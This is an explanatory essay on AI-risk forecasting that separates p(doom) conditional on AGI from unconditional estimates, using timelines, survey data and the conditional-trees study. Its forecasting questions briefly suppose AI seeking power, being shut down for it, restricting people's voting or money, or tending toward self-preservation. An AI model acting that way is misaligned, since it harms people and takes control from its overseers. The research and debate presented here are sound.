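If she publishes 90%, she frightens the world into acting and the true risk falls to 9%. If she anticipates this and publishes 9%, hardly anyone acts and the true risk is 82%. Only a published figure of 47.4% would match the resulting risk. In some cases no figure would match. For example, if governments imposed a halt whenever she published 50% or more, and otherwise did nothing, the true risk would be zero after any figure of at least 50% and 90% after any lower one.

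No forecaster has that much power, and the response might not be a halt. WBHM also mentions critics who say that people warning of doom are unwittingly hyping AI, which might bring in more money and speed up development. At Harvard, an hour of argument and discussion moved the average answer of an already worried audience by about six points. Any one published number probably has a tiny effect on whether somebody builds superintelligence, though a bestselling book or a survey that politicians keep quoting could matter more.

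Conditional estimates mostly avoid the problem. The 90% in the example stays at 90% whether or not readers demand a halt, although a warning that made developers more careful could lower it. Yudkowsky makes a related complaint in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. He writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of doom given what people do. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters objected that he had not specified whose policy he meant, or how low the risk must fall to count as prevention. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given each safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing between strategies than the unconditional probability.

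If a conditional warning persuades people not to build a technology, the warning is never tested. Soares told Bateman that people sometimes cite the hole in the ozone layer to him as a scare that came to nothing. He tells them that the ozone layer healed because countries banned the chemicals that were damaging it.

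## Combining a conditional estimate with a forecast of arrival dates

Governments or companies that hold AGI back may only delay it, and whether a delay makes catastrophe less likely depends on how the risk changes with the date. Multiplying one conditional estimate by one arrival probability treats AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2095 as equally dangerous. A forecaster who thinks they differ can start from a timeline distribution, which spreads the probability of arrival over different years, and give each period its own risk. The procedure has six steps:

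1. Check that the timeline and the risk estimates refer to the same kind of AI, at the same stage. A date when AGI becomes feasible does not belong with a risk that assumes somebody has built it.
2. Choose a horizon for the catastrophe.
3. Divide the years before the horizon into periods and find the probability that the AI arrives in each. Whatever remains is the probability that it does not arrive in time.
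4. For each period, estimate the chance of a catastrophe by the horizon if the AI arrives then.
5. Estimate the same chance if the AI does not arrive by the horizon.
6. Multiply each probability by its risk and add the results.

This is the law of total probability with more than two cases. If T₁, T₂ and so on stand for arrival in the first period, the second and so on, then:

P(C) = P(T₁) × P(C | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(C | T₂) + … + P(not T) × P(C | not T)

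An invented forecaster with a horizon of 2100 might fill it in like this:

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 2036 to 2060 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 2061 to 2100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Not by 2100 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | – | 8.6% |

More than half of her total comes from the first row, although she gives AGI by 2035 less than a one-in-three chance. If an interviewer asked her only about AGI that arrives by 2035, she would say 15%. A reader who multiplied that 15% by her 80% chance of AGI this century would get 12%, which is about two-fifths higher than her actual total.

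Published timelines usually give cumulative probabilities. Hers would be 30% by 2035, 60% by 2060 and 80% by 2100, and a reader would have to subtract each figure from the next to recover the middle column. Multiplying the cumulative figures by the risks would count the early arrivals three times and give 14.6%.

Her average risk given AGI by 2100 is 8.5% divided by 80%, or 10.6%. That average depends on her timeline. If she moved 20 percentage points of probability from the second row to the first, she would still give AGI an 80% chance by 2100, and her risk estimate for each period would be the same, but her total would rise to 9.6% and her average conditional estimate to 11.9%. Combining one person's conditional estimate with another's timeline therefore assumes either that the two people have similar timelines or that the arrival date makes little difference to the risk.

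In *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), Metaculus asks forecasters to estimate the risk separately for each of five arrival periods. A forecaster who put much the same question to an online forum gave a 65% risk for AGI before 2025, falling in steps of five points to 45% for AGI after 2060. Weighting these risks by the forecaster's own timeline, which put 38% after 2060, gives a total of about 50%. With these risks, any timeline would give a total between 45% and 65%. In the invented table the risks run from 0.5% to 15%, so a change of timeline can change the total by a much larger factor.

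### Why the risk might depend on the date

One reason, which the 2026 panelists also gave, is that a later arrival leaves more time to prepare.

The other reason is that late arrivals leave less time for a catastrophe before the horizon, so even a forecaster who thinks extra preparation does no good will give them a lower risk. Suppose she believes that AGI has a 16% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe, whenever it arrives. She expects half of these catastrophes within 20 years of arrival, half of the rest within the next 20, and so on. She therefore puts the risk by 2100 at 14.6% if AGI arrives in 2030, 8% if it arrives in 2080 and about 2.5% if it arrives in 2095.

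A fall like this can easily be mistaken for evidence that delay makes AI safer. Asking the same forecaster about a later horizon is one way to check. By 2200 her three figures would all lie between 15.6% and 16%, so the fall would almost disappear. If another forecaster's figures still fell steeply at that horizon, that forecaster would have to think that something about late arrival makes AGI less dangerous.

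Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models how preparation reduces the risk. In his simpler versions, the risk falls at a constant rate for as long as safety work continues. In later versions, the rate varies. He assumes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they can study AGI itself, he assumes very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that.

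These rates are unmeasured assumptions, but if they are roughly right, the risk may depend more on what developers do after they reach AGI than on the year they reach it. A company that reached AGI in 2045 and released its system at once could be taking a bigger risk than one that reached it in 2030 and spent two years testing. A forecaster who agrees with Bostrom would need to split each row of her table by whether developers pause before release.

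### Why delay need not lower the risk

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes with less public oversight. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when they needed it. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while AI development was paused, a build-up that researchers call an overhang. AI could then advance suddenly when the pause ended, before anyone had learned to live with the systems in between.

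The forecaster with the 50% total had similar doubts. A longer wait might leave less time to study powerful systems, if they appeared only shortly before AGI. Countries and companies might also be less inclined to cooperate by then. On balance, this forecaster still thought later arrival was somewhat safer.

The risk from AGI arriving in 2070 could vary considerably depending on what delayed it, because the cause determines whether an overhang builds up. If chips stopped improving, there would be no unused improvements to release. But if researchers lacked one important idea, chips may have improved for decades in the meantime, and the discovery could then cause a sudden jump in capabilities even though nobody paused AI development.

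Bostrom lists possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and many of them involve pauses that governments design or enforce badly. His list is therefore a good reason not to assume that risk falls with every year of delay, but only weak evidence that it rises. As with the 2026 panel's slow-progress worlds, worlds where AGI arrives late may also be safer for reasons unrelated to the delay, so the invented forecaster's 5% for AGI after 2060 is not an estimate of the risk if governments held AGI back until then.

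Bostrom's main argument for moving fairly quickly is a separate one. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths. In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, which is 1 minus 40/1,400. The calculation counts only people alive today. The argument concerns how much risk is worth accepting, so a forecaster could agree with it without changing her table of risks.

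### The expert panel's timeline

In April and May 2026, during the eighth wave of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

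The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. A reader in a hurry could take that as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the year assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the implied chance by 2050 is:

80% × 50% = 40%

On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the resulting probability rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the headline. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies a 40% chance by then.

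The expert panel's timeline divides the future into five equally likely cases. The next table combines these cases with the invented forecaster's risks, using the nearest row of her table for each period.

| When most panelists agree AGI exists | Implied probability | Invented risk by 2100 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 10% | 2% |
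| 2066 to 2099 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Not before 2100 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total | 100% | – | 8.1% |

The total is close to her own 8.6%, because the panel also gives AGI an 80% chance this century but expects it somewhat later.

The two definitions don't match exactly. Panelists might take years to agree that AGI exists, so AGI itself would arrive earlier than these dates. If AGI caused a catastrophe before they agreed, the case would fall in the last row of the table, where the risk is only 0.5%. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe should either raise that figure or use a timeline for AGI itself.

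### Earlier arrival dates

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It criticises their definition of AGI as too strict in requiring skill with robots, which an AI could lack and still do most remote work, and too loose in not requiring the ability to carry out long projects.

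People at the AI companies have quickly moved their forecasts for AGI to earlier dates. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 was talking about 2028 or 2029. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November. Both men work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, though they also see its new systems before the public does.

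Much of the change in November followed a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

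A reader cannot put this forecast straight into a table for AGI, because it is about a superhuman AI researcher, and AGI could follow that milestone within months or take years. The forecast is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If "probably" means 60%, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, the unconditional probability is 60% × 75%, or 45%. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that these timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted together to limit the pace.

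The evidence for the shorter dates is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report. An Anthropic co-founder said that publishing the data could have helped competitors. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He writes that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between those figures and the forecasts is growing.

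The panel's dates may also err in the other direction, by being too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts' forecasts were closer but also too slow. In a small example from the panel's eighth wave, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already added a model to its chart that managed 3.1 hours.

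The panel's 20% chance of arrival by 2039 is probably too low, but Naam's figures are a good reason not to replace it with near-certainty by 2030. A forecaster who is unsure can run the calculation with both timelines. Suppose the invented forecaster changes her chances of arrival to 70% by 2035, 20% from 2036 to 2060 and 5% from 2061 to 2100, with a 5% chance of no arrival. If she keeps her original risk estimate for each period, her total risk of catastrophe becomes 12.8%. Multiplying her old average conditional estimate of 10.6% by the new 95% chance of arrival would give only 10.1%, because that ignores the shift towards the years she considers most dangerous.

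### When arrival is nearly certain

The two kinds of estimate converge as AGI becomes more likely to be built. If the conditional estimate stays at 20%, raising the chance of AGI from 50% to 95% raises the unconditional estimate from 10% to 19%, even though AGI is judged no more dangerous than before.

The conditional and unconditional estimates are probably only a few percentage points apart in a survey of AI safety leaders. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event for people who work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers shared, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in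 the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way.

The 25% is unconditional, because the organisers did not tell anyone to assume AGI. They also did not ask for the chance of AGI by 2100. Anyone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2033 must give it at least 50% by 2100, and most presumably put it far higher. If they put it at 95%, and there is no risk without AGI, the conditional estimate is 25% divided by 95%, or about 26%.

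Some people who expect early dates still give a long wait a higher probability than that. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence included a 10% chance of dates after 2195. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, but even if the safety leaders gave AGI only an 88% chance of arriving by 2100, their conditional estimate would be 28%. Most respondents would not notice the difference between 25% and 28% when writing down an answer.

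The wording of the question could matter more than the conversion. The question covers extinction from every cause, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad. If two of the 25 percentage points had nothing to do with AI, a 95% chance of arrival would give a conditional estimate for AI of about 24%, which is lower than the unconditional 25% for all causes.

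These respondents had chosen to work on such threats, and some critics objected that the organisers had invited mostly people from one school of thought about AI. A broader group would include more people for whom the two kinds of estimate differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can ever build it. Someone certain that nobody can build AGI has no conditional estimate to report. The poll is too small and informal to show how common either view is.

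### Why group averages cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying a group's medians can misstate its median total, as the example of three forecasters in the first section showed. Multiplying its averages can also misstate its average total, and an example with two people shows by how much.

| | Chance that AGI arrives | Risk if it does | Own total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 30% | 27% |
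| Second person | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 55% | 15.5% | 13.6% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 55% × 15.5%, or 8.5%, but the average of the totals is 13.6%. The person who thinks AGI is dangerous also thinks it is likely, and the product of the averages ignores that connection. In general:

average total = average arrival probability × average conditional estimate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two answers rise and fall together. Here the arrival probabilities lie 35 points either side of their average, and the risks lie 14.5 points either side of theirs. The covariance is 35% × 14.5%, or 5.1%, which equals the missing amount. If the two people swapped their conditional estimates, the averages in the first two columns would stay the same, but the totals would be 0.9% and 6%, and their average would be 3.5%.

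Division fails for the same reason. Dividing the average total of 13.6% by the average arrival probability of 55% gives a conditional estimate of 24.7%, well above the true average of 15.5%, because it gives extra weight to the person who thinks AGI is likely.

Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, though the correlation between year and risk was weak (−0.25). Multiplying averages for a group like that would give a slightly low answer. If everyone in the group put the probability of AGI this century between 90% and 100%, and their conditional estimates varied as much as their published totals did, the product would be wrong by little more than one percentage point. In a group that includes both believers and sceptics, like the two people in the table, the error can be bigger than the answer.

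Medians are less predictable, because there is no simple correction to add. Suppose three people give arrival probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, and their three conditional estimates are 30%, 10% and 1%. The medians are 50% and 10%, and their product is 5%. The median of the three totals depends on who gave which answer:

| Conditional estimates of the people who gave 90%, 50% and 20% | Their totals | Median total |
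|---|---|---|
| 30%, 10%, 1% | 27%, 5%, 0.2% | 5% |
| 1%, 30%, 10% | 0.9%, 15%, 2% | 2% |
| 10%, 30%, 1% | 9%, 15%, 0.2% | 9% |

The product of the medians is right in the first row, where the same person is in the middle on both questions, but too high in the second and too low in the third. This is one reason the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises produced two totals, 0.2% and 1%. The 40% chance of AGI by 2050 from the panel's eighth wave is also a product of two medians, so the median panelist's own probability could be somewhat higher or lower.

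The remedy is to calculate each person's total first, period by period if they gave a timeline, and then take the average or median. This requires each person to have answered both questions. If a survey team put the two questions to different people, nobody can know how the answers would have paired up, so readers can only calculate a range. For the four numbers in the two-person example, the range is 3.5% to 13.6%.

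## What is lost when the two are treated as the same

The table below collects the main estimates from the earlier sections. The last column gives an unconditional figure for published estimates that assume advanced AI arrives, and a conditional figure for those that do not.

| Whose estimate | What it assumes | Horizon | Outcome | Published figure | The other kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
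| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI exists at some point | None | "Extremely bad" | 5% | About 4.5% by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Nothing | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10% | Cannot be worked out |
| Ord | Nothing | 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 20% |
| Fodor | Nothing | 2120 | Existential catastrophe | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Beckstead | AGI by 2070 | None | Existential catastrophe from loss of control | 15% | About 6%, counting only AGI built by 2070 |
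| Open Philanthropy's judges | AGI by 2070 | None | Existential catastrophe from loss of control | 5% to 50% | Cannot be worked out |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Nothing | 2070 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 5% | 7.9% if APS systems are feasible |
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | Nothing | 2070 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 1% | About 1.3% if APS systems are feasible |
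| The same superforecasters | AGI by 2070 | 2200 | Extinction or loss of most future potential | 6% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Nothing | 2100 | Extinction | 0.225% | 1% given AGI by 2070 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Nothing | 2100 | Extinction | 2% | 6% given AGI by 2070 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Slow or rapid progress to 2030 | 2100 | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | Roughly 3% to 8% |
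| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Nothing | 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% | About 26%, if AGI by 2100 is 95% likely |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Somebody builds superintelligence with roughly current techniques | None | Everyone dies | No number | Cannot be worked out |

Three cells in the last column are empty for different reasons. The question behind the researchers' 10% covers every kind of AI and has no deadline, so no published arrival probability matches it. Open Philanthropy did not publish its judges' probability of AGI by 2070. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no probability for their claim or for a halt. Most of the other conversions leave out any risk that remains if the AI in question is not built. Only the tournament's participants gave both kinds of estimate directly for the same horizon.

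### Figures with no stated condition

Many of the p(doom) figures people quote in conversation couldn't go in the table. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some of the ways people use the term. The term can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or the chance that we die soon after AGI or superintelligence arrives, assuming it does. Some people also include nuclear war and climate change.

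The post recommends dropping the term "p(doom)" and describing exactly which events are meant. One commenter suggested splitting it into p(doom | AGI) and p(AGI). Another doubted that this would make the numbers more reliable, since doom happens at most once and so leaves no track record. Splitting the number doesn't solve that problem, but it at least shows which of the two probabilities people disagree about. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* does this by giving the superforecasters' estimate for AGI together with its condition and the chance that the condition holds.

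Press reports often give a time frame for AI catastrophe without saying whether the estimate assumes that advanced AI is built. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI kills off humanity in the next decade. The omission does not affect this claim, because both kinds of estimate are above zero if AGI might arrive and might then kill everyone. It would make a large difference if the report gave a specific probability, because many people doubt that AGI will arrive within ten years.

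A condition can also disappear when someone repeats a figure. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* is a prediction market on whether the median answer to the HLMI question will exceed 5% in the next AI Impacts survey. The page quotes the full question, including the instruction to assume that HLMI will exist, but the title omits that instruction and changes HLMI to AGI.

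### What people disagree about

A gap between two unconditional estimates doesn't show whether people disagree about the chance that advanced AI is built or about the danger if it is. Among participants in the 2022 tournament who also answered the follow-up survey, the AI experts' median risk of extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. If the two groups had disagreed only about whether AGI was coming, the gap should have closed once both assumed AGI by 2070. But Hadshar reports medians of 6% and 1% on that assumption, still a sixfold gap.

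The arrival forecasts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* fit this account. The experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance and the superforecasters 13%, a ratio of about one and a half, and six times one and a half is nine. Swapping the two forecasts would also change the totals little. If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% and kept their own views of the danger, their total would rise from 0.225% to 0.29%. If the experts adopted the superforecasters' 13%, their total would fall from 2% to 1.65%.

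For transformative AI, the experts and superforecasters differ fourfold on the chance that it arrives (15% against 3.8%) and threefold on the risk if it does (3% against 1%). Even if the superforecasters adopted the experts' 15%, their total would reach only 0.32%, because most of the risk they see is in worlds without an economic boom.

The sixfold gap may understate the disagreement, because the follow-up question did not name AI as the cause. If half a percentage point of each group's answer had nothing to do with AI, the remaining 5.5% and 0.5% would differ elevenfold.

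Matching totals can hide a disagreement too, as they did for the two reviewers of Carlsmith's report who both arrived at about 2%.

### Looking for events that would change people's minds

Once people know they disagree about danger, they can look for events that would narrow the disagreement. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave a probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions with definite answers.

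Eight sceptical superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these and other ratings to choose a shortlist of 13, including two popular questions from Metaculus. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, while 11 experts who were worried about AI each answered three or six chosen at random. On average, the experts put the risk of extinction at 16.8% and the superforecasters put it at 0.25%.

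All eight superforecasters had already debated the subject at length in another project, so their scepticism was not a first reaction to unfamiliar arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, which measures how far the answer would move a forecaster's estimate on average. For an event E, it is:

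Value of information = P(E) × D(if E happens) + P(not E) × D(if E does not happen)

D is the size of the change in her estimate. The researchers measured it with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity from information theory. For a change from an old probability q to a new one p, it is:

D = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

They then divided each score by the highest possible score, which gives the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. An event that would greatly change her forecast scores low if she is almost sure it won't happen, and so does a likely event that wouldn't change it.

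One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. If that happened, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.1% to 10%. That scenario therefore accounted for half of the forecaster's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). The question scored 25% for this forecaster, far more than for anyone else in the group.

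The next table shows some of the leading questions and the Metaculus question about AI matching human intelligence. "Risk multiplied by" is the average factor by which forecasters would multiply their estimates if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Risk multiplied by | Score | Experts: chance | Risk multiplied by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, which nobody intended, and the response does little good | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
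| AI keeps many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 54% | 1.4 | 3% |
| Heavy investment in AI but poor prospects for safety by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 19% | 4.2 | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 46% | 1.5 | 14.7% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | 53% | 1 | 0.1% | 60% | 1.4 | 4.2% |

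The bottom row comes closest to a question about arrival. The two groups gave similar chances that AI would match human intelligence by 2040, but on average the superforecasters said this would not change their estimate of the risk. They could have raised it, since learning that an event with a 53% chance will happen can multiply a forecaster's risk estimate by up to 1.9 (1 divided by 0.53). The limit exists because the risk from worlds where the event happens cannot exceed the total risk. Their answers again suggest that the two groups mainly disagree about how dangerous such AI would be.

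The question about aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people want, combines whether AGI exists with whether it is dangerous. "No aligned AGI by 2070" is true if AGI exists but is badly aligned, and also if nobody has built AGI. On learning that it was true, the experts would raise their estimates and the superforecasters would lower theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took it as a sign that AGI did not exist. Asking separately whether AGI exists and whether it is aligned would avoid the confusion.

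Public forecasting sites focus on how fast AI will advance. In the researchers' sample of questions from these sites, 48% of the topic labels were for AI capabilities or investment, 12% for alignment and 7% for harms. For the interview questions, the shares were 36%, 20% and 20%. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, the superforecasters found the interview questions nine times as informative on average as popular questions from the sites.

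The rankings are fragile. Only four to eight people in each group rated a given question, one very high rating could put a question at the top, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues present the scores mainly as a demonstration of the method. The study also recruited worried experts and sceptical superforecasters, so we can't tell whether the differences between the groups come from their professions or from their opinions about AI.

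### When estimates change

An unconditional estimate can rise because people expect AI sooner, even if nobody thinks it has become more dangerous. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median estimate of the risk if HLMI is built was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the date by which HLMI was 50% likely moved from 2060 to 2047. On the halving curve used earlier for this survey, the chance of HLMI by 2040 rises from 28% to 39%. Multiplying each by 5% gives an unconditional risk by 2040 of 1.4% in 2022 and 1.9% in 2023. A newspaper could report that researchers' estimate of the risk had risen by more than a third in a year, and many readers would assume that the researchers had learned something alarming about how AI behaves.

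A rise in the chance that advanced AI is built can also hide progress in safety. If safety research cut the conditional estimate from 20% to 12% while the probability of arrival rose from 50% to 90%, the unconditional estimate would rise from 10% to 10.8%. Someone who saw only the unconditional estimates would conclude that the research had achieved nothing.

Two of the superforecasters in the conditional-trees study raised their estimates of extinction about fourfold between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have changed their minds. The overall estimates don't show whether the two forecasters now expected powerful AI sooner or considered it more dangerous.

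The 2026 expert panel should make such changes easier to interpret. If its members later raise their probability of rapid progress but keep their estimate of the risk under rapid progress at 10%, readers will know that only the members' expectations about speed have changed.

### Evidence applied to the wrong figure

News that AI progress has stalled should lower a forecaster's probability that AGI will arrive, and therefore her unconditional estimate of catastrophe. It should change her conditional estimate only if such news is more or less likely in worlds where AGI leads to catastrophe than in worlds where it turns out well.

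Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 8%. After a slowdown, she lowers the chance of arrival to 20%, so her total should fall to 4%. If she forgets that the 20% risk of catastrophe already assumes AGI arrives, she might halve that too, to 10%. Her total would then be 2%, because she would have counted the slowdown twice.

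A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that language models will never become AGI but that real AGI, when it comes, will probably be hard to align. They can give a low probability of doom by 2030 and a high one by 2100 without contradicting themselves. Their doubts about language models are not evidence that AGI would be safe. Those doubts could raise the conditional estimate if safety methods developed for language models did not work on whatever replaced them.

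The tournament's sceptics doubted both that advanced AI would arrive in time and that it would cause a catastrophe if it did. Hadshar sorts the participants' arguments into six groups, only one of which is about whether advanced AI will arrive in time. In that group, sceptics argued that bigger models might stop bringing better results and that past forecasts of advanced AI had a poor record. In the other groups, they argued, for instance, that AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth, or that people would refuse to give it control of critical systems. The Forecasting Research Institute found underestimates of AI progress among the participants. These count against the doubts about bigger models but are irrelevant to whether AI would go to space for resources.

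People who doubt that AGI will arrive soon also tend to doubt that it is dangerous, which makes the two doubts easy to confuse. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that people might be unable to control. The survey measured agreement with statements and did not ask for probabilities. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

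The correlation between these two answers was 0.33, so either one accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the other. Many experts must hold one doubt without the other. The second statement is also ambiguous, because someone could think people overstate the risks either because AGI is far away or because it would be easy to control. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so roughly a fifth or more of the experts must have agreed with that and also thought AGI too distant to worry about. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes from less advanced AI.

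Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research may explain much of the scepticism. Experts who knew less about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were more likely to say that people overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23). They were not significantly more likely to think AGI is too far away to worry about. This could be because reading about safety affects people's views of the danger more than their views of when AGI will arrive, but the difference between the correlations is small. Causation could also run the other way, since people who see little danger have less reason to read about it. About 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

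### Decisions that need one number or the other

A government deciding whether to let companies build AGI needs to know how dangerous AGI would be if they did. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a handful of voters gave the lowest p(doom) at which developing AGI would be unacceptable, and their median was 1%. Someone with the tournament superforecasters' median views puts the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, which is below that limit. Assuming AGI by 2070, her estimate reaches the limit, at 1% by 2100, and exceeds it, at 3% by 2200. Her total is low partly because she doubts that AGI will arrive by 2070, which is no reason to let a company build it sooner.

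Even the conditional estimate may not be quite the right number for a government deciding whether to permit AGI. If foreign companies would build AGI anyway, one country's ban might lower the risk only slightly, so its government should compare the risk if it permits AGI with the risk if it does not. Another commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* agreed with Yudkowsky that a p(doom) stated without conditions ignores what people do about AI, and added that such a number can seem like a fixed fact of nature.

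The chance that AGI is built matters when deciding how much to spend on preparation. Suppose a research programme would cut the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built from 20% to 18%. If AGI has a 50% chance of being built, the programme lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If the chance is 5%, it lowers the total risk by a tenth of a point. A funder who looked only at the conditional estimates would value the programme equally in both cases.

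The total risk isn't enough to decide the budget either. Hadshar points out that if nothing can reduce the risk from AI, its size should make no difference to spending. The superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). Yet when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, they gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, they divided $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending on such risks, and put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI risk was getting too little money at the time.

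### When the difference hardly matters

One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that these distinctions "don't matter that much" if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly. Nearly all the risk would then fall in the first few years after AGI. The time horizon would therefore matter less once AGI exists, but a forecaster would still need to say whether AGI will arrive.

For people who are nearly certain that it will, such as most of the AI safety leaders, the objection is right.

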